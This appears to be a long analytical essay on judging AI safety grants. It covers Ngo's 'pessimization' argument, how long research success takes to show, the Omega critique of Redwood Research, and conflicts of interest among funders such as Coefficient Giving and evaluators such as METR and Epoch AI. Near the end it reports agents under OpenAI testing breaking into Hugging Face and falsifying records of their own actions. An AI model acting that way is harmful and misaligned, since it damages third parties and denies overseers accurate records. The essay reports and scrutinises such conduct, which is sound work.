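Ngo's retrospective is about much more than RLHF. He argues that alignment researchers, whose plan was to advance safety faster than AI's capabilities, largely did the opposite, and he calls this tendency "pessimization". (Critics say much the same of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.)

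At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. Several safety-minded researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, because they hoped looking things up would make it more honest. One person on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where in 2020 he helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first published paper presented building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as alignment research, and Ngo points out that Anthropic had to invent the assistant before it could align it.

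This is good evidence that alignment researchers did important work on capabilities, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without them. The DeepMind case is the most informative, since DeepMind's leaders had favoured other approaches and Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, admitted that he hadn't expected Sparrow's method to work. Without Irving, DeepMind would probably have started later, but Ngo doesn't estimate by how much. He also rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, since she ignores how quickly computing was improving. If he's right, OpenAI's researchers made these models arrive sooner, and their credit or blame is for how much sooner.

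Ngo relies heavily on his own memory. After seeing more evidence, he withdrew one claim, that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale. Some of his evidence is better than memory, though. When he reread an old post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found he had strongly downvoted it at the time.

He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reliably reason about effects on that scale. He is confident, however, that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power. This judgment about trust can be right even if the acceleration turns out to have done no harm.

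A funder can't judge how much good the field has done without the estimate Ngo declines to make, and several people who replied to his posts asked for it. One wanted to know how the balance between safety and capabilities would have looked if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another thought capabilities had been easier to advance, so a poor balance needn't mean anybody chose badly. A third argued that Anthropic had produced more good safety work than whichever company would otherwise have been in its place.

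Some alignment researchers argue that somebody else would have built the same systems anyway. Ngo replies that the somebody else was usually another alignment researcher with the same excuse, though each of them may have been right that the systems would have been built without them. Sempere gives a similar example in which ten people release a copy of the language model GPT-2, and the first release does all the damage, worth 10 million. The counterfactual formula assigns no damage to any of them, because the other nine would have released it anyway, while the Shapley value assigns 1 million to each. Parfit also thought that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

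Ngo can therefore hold the whole group responsible even if every member was replaceable, but only if the group could have acted differently. The group wasn't united, since by Ngo's own account Christiano opposed scaling GPT-2 and Irving supported it. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo's first post, also doubts that a better strategy was available. A pact between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have had to deal with other companies close behind. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3.

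These figures show that a pact would have been hard to maintain by then. They are weaker evidence that Meta and xAI would have been as advanced if the other three had held back from the start, because both companies could copy methods already known to work.

People can use the same argument to dismiss the field's achievements. An outsider commenting on the forum page for *The AI people have been right a lot* thought any company trying to make a reliable product would have had strong reasons to do work like Redwood Research's anyway. Anyone who excuses RLHF because others would have developed it should apply the same test to the safety research they admire. The answers may differ because companies have more to gain from a better chatbot than from a test for deception, so each case needs its own estimate of how much later others would have done the work.

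Researchers who choose not to publish an idea get little credit for it, whether or not withholding it helps. A member of ACS, a small research group, replied to Ngo that in early 2023 the group had discussed several obvious ways to make language models better at carrying out tasks and had deliberately not written them up. Other people developed similar ideas anyway, so withholding them may have caused only a short delay. It also left ACS with no publication to show a funder, and the group had trouble raising money and keeping staff.

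## How long must a reviewer wait, and do early verdicts hold up?

A reviewer who wants to know what a grant achieved also has to decide when to assess it. Sempere waited at least two years before auditing the LTFF's grantees, and he still had no verdict on 48% of the money. In other fields, important work has sometimes taken decades to attract notice, although the best-known figures for the delay are less reliable than they seem.

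### How long recognition takes in other fields

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed that the citation histories of very different papers follow one pattern. Citations rise and then fade as the work ages. Three numbers describe each paper: its fitness (how strongly it attracts citations compared with other papers), its immediacy (how soon it reaches its peak) and its longevity (how slowly it fades). In their model, the total number of citations a paper eventually receives depends only on its fitness, λ:

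$$c^{\infty} = m\,(e^{\lambda} - 1)$$

Here *m* is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30. A paper with a fitness of 1 would eventually receive about 52 citations and one with a fitness of 2 about 192, whether the citations came quickly or slowly at first. A reviewer who slightly misjudges a paper's fitness from its first few years can therefore be badly wrong about its eventual citation total.

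They claimed that a few years of citations could predict the range of later citations for most papers. Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks disputed this in 2014. When they repeated the analysis, the model predicted later citations less accurately than a paper's early citations alone did. The original team replied that overfitting caused this result and that a standard correction would avoid it.

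Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for papers that people had ignored for years and then suddenly started citing. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and measured how far the actual counts fell below the line. Among 22 million papers, they found no clear boundary between these "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition wasn't exceptional. By their measure, for example, citations of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete didn't take off until 1994, and citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis didn't take off until 2002.

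Statisticians had been using Pearson's method for decades by then, mostly without citing him, so his paper seemed dormant partly because citations didn't record its use. Sleeping beauties are also easy to identify only after they start being cited. Most papers that go uncited for ten years stay uncited, and they can't all be as important as Pearson's.

Early citation counts may be a fair guide to a typical paper's value but still be low for some of the most valuable papers, which is a particular problem for hits-based funders.

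People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed the evidence in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. Several studies had arrived at an average of about 17 years, but they had measured different parts of the process, so their agreement meant less than it seemed to. The delays also varied a lot, and some of the delay was useful time spent checking that treatments were safe. The 17-year figure is therefore not a sound estimate for AI safety work.

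### Why AI safety is different

Some AI safety work is adopted much faster than a new medicine. OpenAI described InstructGPT in January 2022 and that November released ChatGPT, which it trained with similar methods. A company can also start using a new test for dangerous capabilities before its next release.

Researchers can't fully test some other methods until the models they are meant for exist. A method for catching a highly capable system in a deception is one example, and experiments on weaker systems may fail for uninteresting reasons. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss a 2023 project of this kind at Redwood Research, the AI safety nonprofit they work for. Greenblatt recalls that the models they were using were "just very dumb", which made much of the work harder. The resulting paper also received far less attention than another group's similar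 work, which he attributes largely to promotion.

Some research is never published. The last section described ideas for improving language models that ACS deliberately didn't write up. Redwood also left a good deal of its early research unpublished, mainly because it wanted the results to guide its own next steps. Such work may have been useful, but outside reviewers can't discover it later, so waiting longer won't help them.

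### What a two-year review misses

Assume that half of all eventual successes become visible within five years, and that those still hidden appear at a constant rate. The share visible after *t* years is then:

$$1 - 2^{-t/5}$$

This gives 24% after two years, 50% after five and 75% after ten. A reviewer who treats everything that hasn't succeeded within two years as a failure will find about one in four of the eventual successes.

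The undercount is worse for slow work. The table repeats the calculation for two other kinds of project, with delays chosen only for illustration.

| Time for half of successes to appear | Visible after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (perhaps a testing tool) | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 years | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 years (perhaps basic theory) | 13% | 29% | 50% |

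If the fast and slow projects eventually produce the same number of successes, reviewers will count almost six fast successes for every slow one after two years. A funder that trusted that count would move money towards testing tools, and researchers who noticed would start proposing more of them.

She can't easily correct for this, because she would need to know how long successes typically take to appear, which nobody has measured for AI safety. Say she finds five successes among 40 grants after two years. If half of successes appear within five years, she would divide by 24% and estimate that about 21 grants will eventually succeed. If half appear within three years, the estimate is 14, and if that takes ten years, it is 39.

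A reviewer can still estimate how much silence should count against a grant. With the five-year figure, a project that started with a 50% chance of success and has nothing to show after two years should still have a 43% chance. After ten years of silence, its chance falls to 20%. This fits Sempere's experience of finding real work behind some grants that had looked like failures.

The model leaves out successes that don't last. A company might adopt a test within months and discover years later that it was measuring the wrong thing. An early reviewer would count the adoption as a success, so early verdicts can be too generous as well as too harsh.

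### An early verdict on Redwood Research

Redwood began its first large research project in mid-2021. Paul Christiano, who joined its board and had proposed one of its original projects, saw "a good chance" that Redwood would significantly increase the amount of useful applied alignment work over the next five to ten years. At the end of March 2023, less than two years after the project began, a long anonymous critique of Redwood appeared on the EA Forum.

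*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (Omega, 2023) was posted from an account shared by several people, including two technical AI safety researchers. They spent at least 50 hours on the critique of Redwood and showed Redwood a draft. They counted just over $21 million in funding for Redwood, with $20 million from Open Philanthropy in two equal grants and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About a third of the total paid for Constellation, an office Redwood ran for itself and other organisations, leaving about $14 million for Redwood's own work.

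In return, Omega saw a few useful pieces of research and only two papers accepted at major conferences. They called the output "underwhelming given the amount of money and staff time invested". The best paper impressed them, but they thought it was no better than one produced mainly by two independent researchers and another by two PhD students. They admitted picking these comparisons from the best work elsewhere.

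Nuño Sempere replied that he thought the argument was missing some steps, because finding equally good papers that cost less doesn't show that Redwood's research should have cost less too. The comparison also has the same kind of selection problem as funders' lists of successes. A fair price for the two cheap papers would include the cost of the many cheap projects that produced nothing worth comparing.

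Omega also compared Redwood with CHAI, an academic group at Berkeley, and wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding but not 3.5 times the output. This ratio seems to include the money for Constellation. If Redwood spent $14 million over two years and CHAI received about $3 million a year, the ratio is closer to 2.3. But only about half of CHAI's researchers worked on catastrophic risks, and counting only half of its budget would raise the ratio to 4.7. Neither ratio is very informative without an agreed way to measure output.

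In a later comment, Omega estimated that Redwood could have produced the same research for $4–8 million over two years. Omega thought that 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone on expanding projects before the research agenda was clear. Avoiding that would have saved at most $4.2 million of the $14 million, leaving a cost of about $10 million. Omega attributed the rest of the difference to mistakes that more experienced staff would have avoided, but didn't show how much each mistake had cost.

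They also listed ties between Redwood and Open Philanthropy. Two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with one of the funder's grantmakers, and a Redwood board member was married to another. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation, and the funder paid Redwood for the space. Omega thought poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organisation had received so much money, though the ties alone don't show this.

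Readers knew less about Omega's own interests. The group said that criticising Redwood under their real names would be professionally unwise, and warned that its members might have something to gain. *Against anonymous hit pieces*, a reply on the forum, objected that readers needed to know what those interests were, and accused Omega of mixing facts with gossip. It suggested that a small panel of trusted people could check anonymous critics' credentials and interests. Such a check would have helped with claims only Omega could vouch for, such as the accounts of Redwood's work culture that staff gave it in confidence, but it matters less for the grant totals, which anyone could check.

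### Was the first project's failure "wholly unsurprising"?

Redwood's first project used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. It aimed for a system that would never, as far as anyone could tell, continue a story with a character being injured. The project fell well short of that aim. In September 2022, Redwood's staff wrote that they still found failures even in randomly chosen examples.

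Omega called this failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect models from deliberately misleading inputs, with little success. On one standard test, the best image classifiers were still right less than half the time when an attacker made barely visible changes to the image. Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem, with no limit on how an attacker could change the input.

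Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood on part of the work, replied that people could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that failed. He said that several of his most successful projects had looked hopeless to people who advised him against them, and that those people could have written what Omega wrote if he had failed. This is a fair warning about hindsight bias, but the same argument could be used to defend a foolish project.

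Nate Thomas, who was Redwood's chief executive, said that the team had reviewed the literature at the start, including the papers Omega cited, and had discussed the plan with relevant experts. He also agreed with a commenter that work on text models was a better comparison than work on images. He had defeated a similar model from Meta by hand in about ten minutes, but needed special tools to defeat Redwood's. That suggests some progress, although the test was informal and was done by the head of the organisation under review.

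Omega had better evidence than most people who claim that a failure was foreseeable, because the earlier failures were on record before Redwood started. But a project that will probably fail can still be worth trying. Omega later clarified that they did not object to the choice of problem, but thought Redwood should have brought a new idea to it.

The criticism that holds up best is that Redwood was too slow to stop its follow-up work. Steinhardt thought Redwood's mistakes were in how it carried out the project. He thought it spent several months on follow-up work that it should have been able to judge within one or two, partly because it didn't know the literature well enough. As one of the project's advisers, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate this.

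He also noted that the project was a "success" by academic standards, because a leading conference accepted the paper. The reviewers seemed to like a feature that Redwood had chosen somewhat arbitrarily more than the one it cared about. Someone judging the project by its publications would have reached the opposite verdict from the people who ran it.

### What the later record changes

In his reply, Thomas conceded that Redwood should be producing more research and that its most important error had been growing too fast. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both at Open Philanthropy, had warned him about this several times before it went wrong. This account comes from his memory, but he is unlikely to have invented it out of self-interest, since he was recalling advice he had wrongly ignored.

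Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave a fuller account in a recorded conversation about two years later. Redwood had planned to double its technical staff every six months, which Shlegeris calls "foolish" in hindsight. It reached about 20 people in 2022, including interns, then shrank as projects disappointed and people left. By late 2023 it had four full-time staff, and then for a while only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained. By the time of the recording, it had grown back to 12.

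The work they are proudest of came after the critique. In 2023 they turned to control, which means safeguards that should work even against a hostile model. They finished their first large study of it in about four months, with two or three people working at a time. They later did influential experiments on whether current models behave deceptively. Greenblatt had most of the main results from one experiment within about six weeks, although finishing the paper took much longer.

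The judgment that this work succeeded is partly their own. Coefficient Giving provides some support for it, since it now lists control alongside interpretability among the technical research it wants to fund. But Omega had criticised this funder's closeness to Redwood.

If the later work is as good as they think, it rebuts the suspicion that Redwood's leaders couldn't do important research. It also weakens Omega's claim that they needed senior machine learning researchers for such work, since neither of them is one by Omega's standards. Yet Shlegeris regrets failing to recruit Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, who were more experienced, and thinks either would have helped a lot. Redwood had been talking seriously with both, which seems to conflict with Omega's impression that it wasn't trying to fill its gap in experience.

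The later record supports Omega's criticism of Redwood's growth, since Redwood did its best work with a much smaller team than the one Omega had called too expensive. The record also supports Omega's doubts about a programme that brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on interpretability. Shlegeris remembers losing confidence in that line of research during a week's break in the programme.

Whether the early money was well spent is harder to judge. A defender could argue that it paid for mistakes the team had to make before it could do better work. Greenblatt first came to Redwood to help write and teach the curriculum for one of its training programmes, so that programme contributed to the later research in a way that a count of papers in 2023 would have missed. Another organisation, ARC Evals, was already calling Redwood's programmes its biggest source of staff, though the person who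 wrote this was socially close to Redwood.

But Redwood might have found Greenblatt with a much smaller budget, so the later success doesn't show that it needed $14 million.

A reviewer also can't tell from good research in 2024 whether Open Philanthropy handled its conflicts of interest properly in 2021, or whether Redwood treated its staff well. Thomas accepted that rapid growth had contributed to some people's bad experiences there. To answer those questions, a reviewer would need records and testimony from the time, which get harder to collect over time.

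Omega's verdict therefore held up better as an account of Redwood's first two years than as a guide to its prospects. They had said they were cautiously optimistic about its future, so a reader who remembered only the word "underwhelming" would have thought their forecast was more confident than it was.

### When waiting costs too much

Christiano's forecast allowed five to ten years, and the first five have only just passed. Someone who expects transformative AI in the early 2030s may not want to wait for the rest, because funders can't act on a verdict that arrives after the important decisions, even if it is correct.

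How long a funder should wait before reviewing its grants depends on when it expects transformative AI. For a rough calculation, suppose a review's value is the share of successes visible so far multiplied by the years left to use its lessons, and that half of successes appear within five years. A funder who expects transformative AI six years after making its grants should then review them after a little under three years, when about 31% of successes are visible. One who expects it in 20 years should wait about seven and a half years, when about 65% are visible. The formula is crude, but it shows why two sensible funders could disagree about whether the same grants are ready for review. The funder who reviews earlier should also be less confident in its conclusions, because fewer of the successes are visible.

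Redwood faced a similar choice about its own growth. Thomas had worried that waiting for a very clear research plan before hiring would slow the organisation's learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute. He later decided he had been wrong. Open Philanthropy may have made the opposite mistake with technical safety research, which Berger thought it had been too slow to fund.

Omega suggested giving young organisations smaller grants until they have a track record. This limits the money lost on a bad early grant, and it might have prevented some of Redwood's worst hiring decisions. But a funder that required visible success after two years before renewing a grant would turn away 87% of the slow projects in the table that would eventually succeed. To avoid that, it would have to renew some grants based on the plan and the people, which is how Redwood got its first $10 million.

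## How closely are reviewers tied to the people they review?

A funder that backs people before they have results has to ask someone who knows them. Because AI safety is a small field, both that person and whoever later reviews the grant are likely to be friends, former colleagues or competitors of the people funded. Many of these ties are public because those involved have disclosed them. A tie gives readers a reason to check a verdict for bias, though it doesn't show that the verdict was biased.

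### Which way the ties push

People usually worry that ties make reviewers too kind. Each kind can also make a reviewer too harsh.

| Tie | How it could soften a verdict | How it could harden one |
|---|---|---|
| Current funding | The reviewer's next grant depends on the people she is judging | She wants to prove that their money hasn't influenced her |
| Hoped-for funding or a job | She wants to stay on good terms with them | They have already turned her down |
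| A shared office or board | She had a part in their decisions | She took a side in their disputes |
| Friendship or family | She doesn't want to hurt them | The relationship ended badly |
| Equity in AI companies | Bad news about a company could cost her money | She owns shares in its competitor |
| Commitment to a research agenda | Their success makes her own work look better | Their agenda competes with hers for money |

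Current funding is the easiest tie to document. The research group Epoch AI lists every donation it has received of $70,000 or more in *Our funding*. Coefficient Giving has made nine of them since June 2022, totaling $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. These nine make up about 96% of the money in the listed donations with a stated amount. Epoch AI would be in an awkward position if it had to review Coefficient Giving. When Coefficient Giving counts Epoch AI among its successes, it is judging its own decision to fund the group.

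Coefficient Giving also pays for Arb Research's yearly survey of technical AI safety research, which covers the whole field, including groups that Coefficient Giving funds. The survey's writers disclose this and try to track work that failed. They also admit to spending only about two hours on each entry. After the third edition was published, someone from one of the groups it covered complained that it gave made-up titles for three of the group's publications and listed a critique that didn't seem to exist. The person complaining blamed a language model, which is a much more likely explanation than malice.

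Nobody discloses the grants and jobs they hope to get. Omega's members thought criticising Redwood under their own names would be professionally unwise, and other critics may have kept quiet for the same reason. Rejected applicants have less to lose by speaking openly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article from June 2026, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research. Coefficient Giving had reportedly declined his request for $1 million, and he described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had reason to be resentful, but he also had first-hand experience of how applicants are treated.

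Equity can create a stronger conflict of interest than a grant because the shares may lose value if the review is unfavourable. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Because of this conflict, he leaves the choice of grants to other people, but he appoints them, and some campaigners for a pause in AI development suspect that his appointees are friendlier to the industry than they themselves realise. Some of the money goes to groups that examine AI companies. METR lists grants recommended by the fund among its sources of income, and Epoch AI lists $646,000 from the fund and $600,000 from Tallinn.

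A shared research agenda is probably the hardest tie to avoid, since the people best able to judge a line of research have often worked on it. When Paul Christiano assessed RLHF, he was defending a method he had helped develop. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) identifies Evan Hubinger, who had a part in three of Manifund's six advertised successes, as a safety researcher at Anthropic. When he chooses grants, he could easily favour projects that resemble his own work or be too hard on projects that compete with it.

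### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

One early grant combined nearly all of these ties. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership in response.

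Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the grant was justified mainly by the partnership with OpenAI, and much less by what the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI did become one of the most important AI companies, so this part of the reasoning has held up, whatever one thinks of the grant.

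According to the disclosures near the end of the page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties may have affected the reasoning as well as the decision. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best met its criteria, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It didn't say which advisers it had asked. It had also talked to other AI labs and safety organisations, which would have given it some protection against hearing only from friends. It considered the informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's an advantage, because they would help the two organisations communicate.

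This doesn't show that Karnofsky would have turned down the same proposal from strangers. DeepMind, the obvious comparison, already belonged to Google and had little use for a grant.

Open Philanthropy wrote in advance that it would judge the partnership by whether it had concretely changed what OpenAI did or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and by whether OpenAI was still among the leading AI groups. It planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It doesn't appear to have published the deeper review. An internal review would have been difficult because Open Philanthropy's staff would have been assessing their executive director's work on OpenAI's board.

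The grant's supporters have since commented on it mostly in informal discussions. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone on the funder's side describes rereading messages from 2016 and discussing the grant with Karnofsky. This person thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money and set up its for-profit company somewhat sooner than 2019, or that its other early donors might have given more. They saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start.

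That last point is surely right, because OpenAI had existed since 2015. But a critic in the same discussion was asking whether the money had helped OpenAI produce results good enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, another $30 million would raise the chance of at least one success from 63% to 73%, but it would make almost no difference if OpenAI could already afford 1,000.

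The defender called this a bad analogy. At Vicarious, an AI lab where the defender had been on the board, investors had put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress. The defender also noted that OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion, enough for about 1,000 draws in the critic's terms. The disagreement depends a good deal on how much of that money OpenAI could have obtained, which neither of them knew.

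There is even less evidence about the board seat, although it was the main reason for the grant. The defender said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but added that any one director's effect is hard to establish and that the law might limit what could be shared. Karnofsky later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development". In the same answer, which *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes, he acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world overall.

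### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela is president. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky is now married to Daniela and works at Anthropic. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. His interests in looking back at the 2017 grant are therefore mixed, because he has his own decision to defend and a stake in OpenAI but works for its closest competitor.

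Karnofsky no longer runs Coefficient Giving, the funder he co-founded, but its grantees include people who study and criticise his employer, Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has directly influenced any grant. This is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider would be unlikely to find such evidence even if it existed.

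An Open Philanthropy employee responded to the broader suspicion that its grantees go easy on AI companies by posting a list of occasions when staff and grantees had publicly criticised the companies. The employee corrected the list after two of the journalists on it turned out never to have received Open Philanthropy money. The list, which the employee called a convenience sample, shows that some grantees criticise the companies, but not how many others hold back.

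Transformer disclosed in its article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. It can be hard to find someone without such ties who knows enough to write about them.

Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for giving by people who have become rich from AI. If so, Coefficient Giving will also be hoping for donations from people whose company some of its grantees evaluate. Those grantees might worry about this even if nobody at Coefficient Giving mentions it.

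### Is the funding still concentrated?

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a July 2026 forum post, argues that the best test of funding concentration is how much grantees rely on a funder, which a count of funders can't show. According to the post, Coefficient Giving gives AI safety at least ten times as much as almost any other funder does.

The gap may be narrowing. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list that its editors update, includes these estimates for four large funders.

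| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Among these four, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 82% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. These figures are rough, because the 2026 column is a forecast and the editors warn that some money may appear in more than one row. The 2025 total listed for Coefficient Giving is also higher than the $351 million it reported itself, perhaps because the two totals cover different kinds of grant.

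*Who Funds the Watchdogs* is a poor guide here. It puts Coefficient Giving's total giving since 2011, for all causes, at about $336 million, while Semafor puts it at $7 billion. Elsewhere the article gives the same $336 million as the total for AI safety grants since 2017. That must also be far too low, since Coefficient Giving committed more than that to AI safety in 2025 alone. The article's estimate that one funder supplies 30 to 40% of the field's money is therefore unreliable too.

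New funders may not make safety groups more independent of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes mostly from its 26% stake in OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. A safety group that replaced a Coefficient Giving grant with one from the foundation would depend less on the field's largest funder and more on the success of a company it might need to criticise.

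Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees could eventually change this much more. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. When Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Within days the share price fell below the offer price, and Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* put the company's value at a little over $1 trillion. If both valuations are right, the pledges fell to about $80 billion in less than a week.

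By the end of November, this money had done little to make funding less concentrated. Takvim reports that none of the pledged money had gone out and that, according to the company's listing documents, the founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Some may have donated money from an earlier sale, in which Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. If much of the later money goes through Coefficient Giving, as Semafor expects, the field will have more donors, but the same small group of people will choose the grants.

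The Next Web concludes that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them. An evaluator that relied on gifts of Anthropic shares would lose income if its report drove the price down. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that donations from Anthropic's employees may converge on groups whose conclusions suit the company, without anyone intending harm, because the employees hear the same information, know the same people, use the same advisers and all gain from Anthropic's success.

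The post also gives reasons to doubt its claim. Anthropic has thousands of employees with different views, some of them probably critical of its safety policy, and people who work for drug companies donate to organisations that criticise drug companies. Governments are spending more on AI safety too. The post presents its claim as a prediction that later donations can test, but too little money has been donated so far to test it.

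### Who pays the outside evaluators?

A group that examines AI companies needs money, access to their models and a lot of computing power, and the companies could provide all three. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted written rules against the resulting conflicts of interest, so *Who Funds the Watchdogs* isn't quite right to say that AI safety has no safeguards against them.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its earlier policy seems to have been looser. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* describes METR accepting donations from such employees, except senior decision-makers, with those donations making up less than half of its funding. METR's current supporters include foundations such as Pew and Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute, and pooled funds run by Longview and others. The current wording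 still seems to allow an Anthropic employee to give to a pooled fund that then chooses to support METR without the donor's involvement.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. The companies aren't obliged to provide it.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, charges for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as they would get in established industries. It won't accept a fee that depends on the result, or separate grants and investments from organisations it expects to evaluate. Because it charges, Apollo doesn't have to rely on a company's generosity, but a customer who dislikes one evaluation can decline to buy the next.

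Epoch AI is funded by both donations and paid work. It has done projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies, so that it has more money if AI advances quickly and its work becomes more important. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch AI a small financial interest in the industry it measures. AI companies also support training programmes. MATS's *Financial Transparency* values the free access OpenAI gave the programme in March 2026 at $120,000.

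In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI itself recruited outsiders to help investigate. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also invited METR and Redwood to study how the agents had behaved.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called METR and Redwood independent research firms. They were independent of OpenAI in that it didn't pay them for the assessment, but they weren't fully independent of each other. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was contracting with METR at the time.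 By late November METR listed him among its technical staff. Cotra had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main early funder.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped them classify the agents' messages, even though some of the agents under investigation had been running on it. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms, and it suggested changes to the structure, emphasis and tone. The version the investigators gave OpenAI had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30.

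Wijk and colleagues disclosed all of this. In a footnote, they said that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledged that these concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also wrote that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to those conclusions, except where they noted them.

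The report is unflattering to OpenAI. It describes roughly 700 agents joining the attack and others learning to falsify parts of the records of their own actions. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. A company hoping for a superficial review would have had little reason to do that.

Greenblatt had an interest in playing the incident up. He is a leading researcher on control, and an incident in which agents tampered with their records makes that research look more urgent. There was also a motive for playing the incident down, and readers can't tell from the text whether either motive affected the report.

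## Do such ties bias reviewers, or make them better informed?

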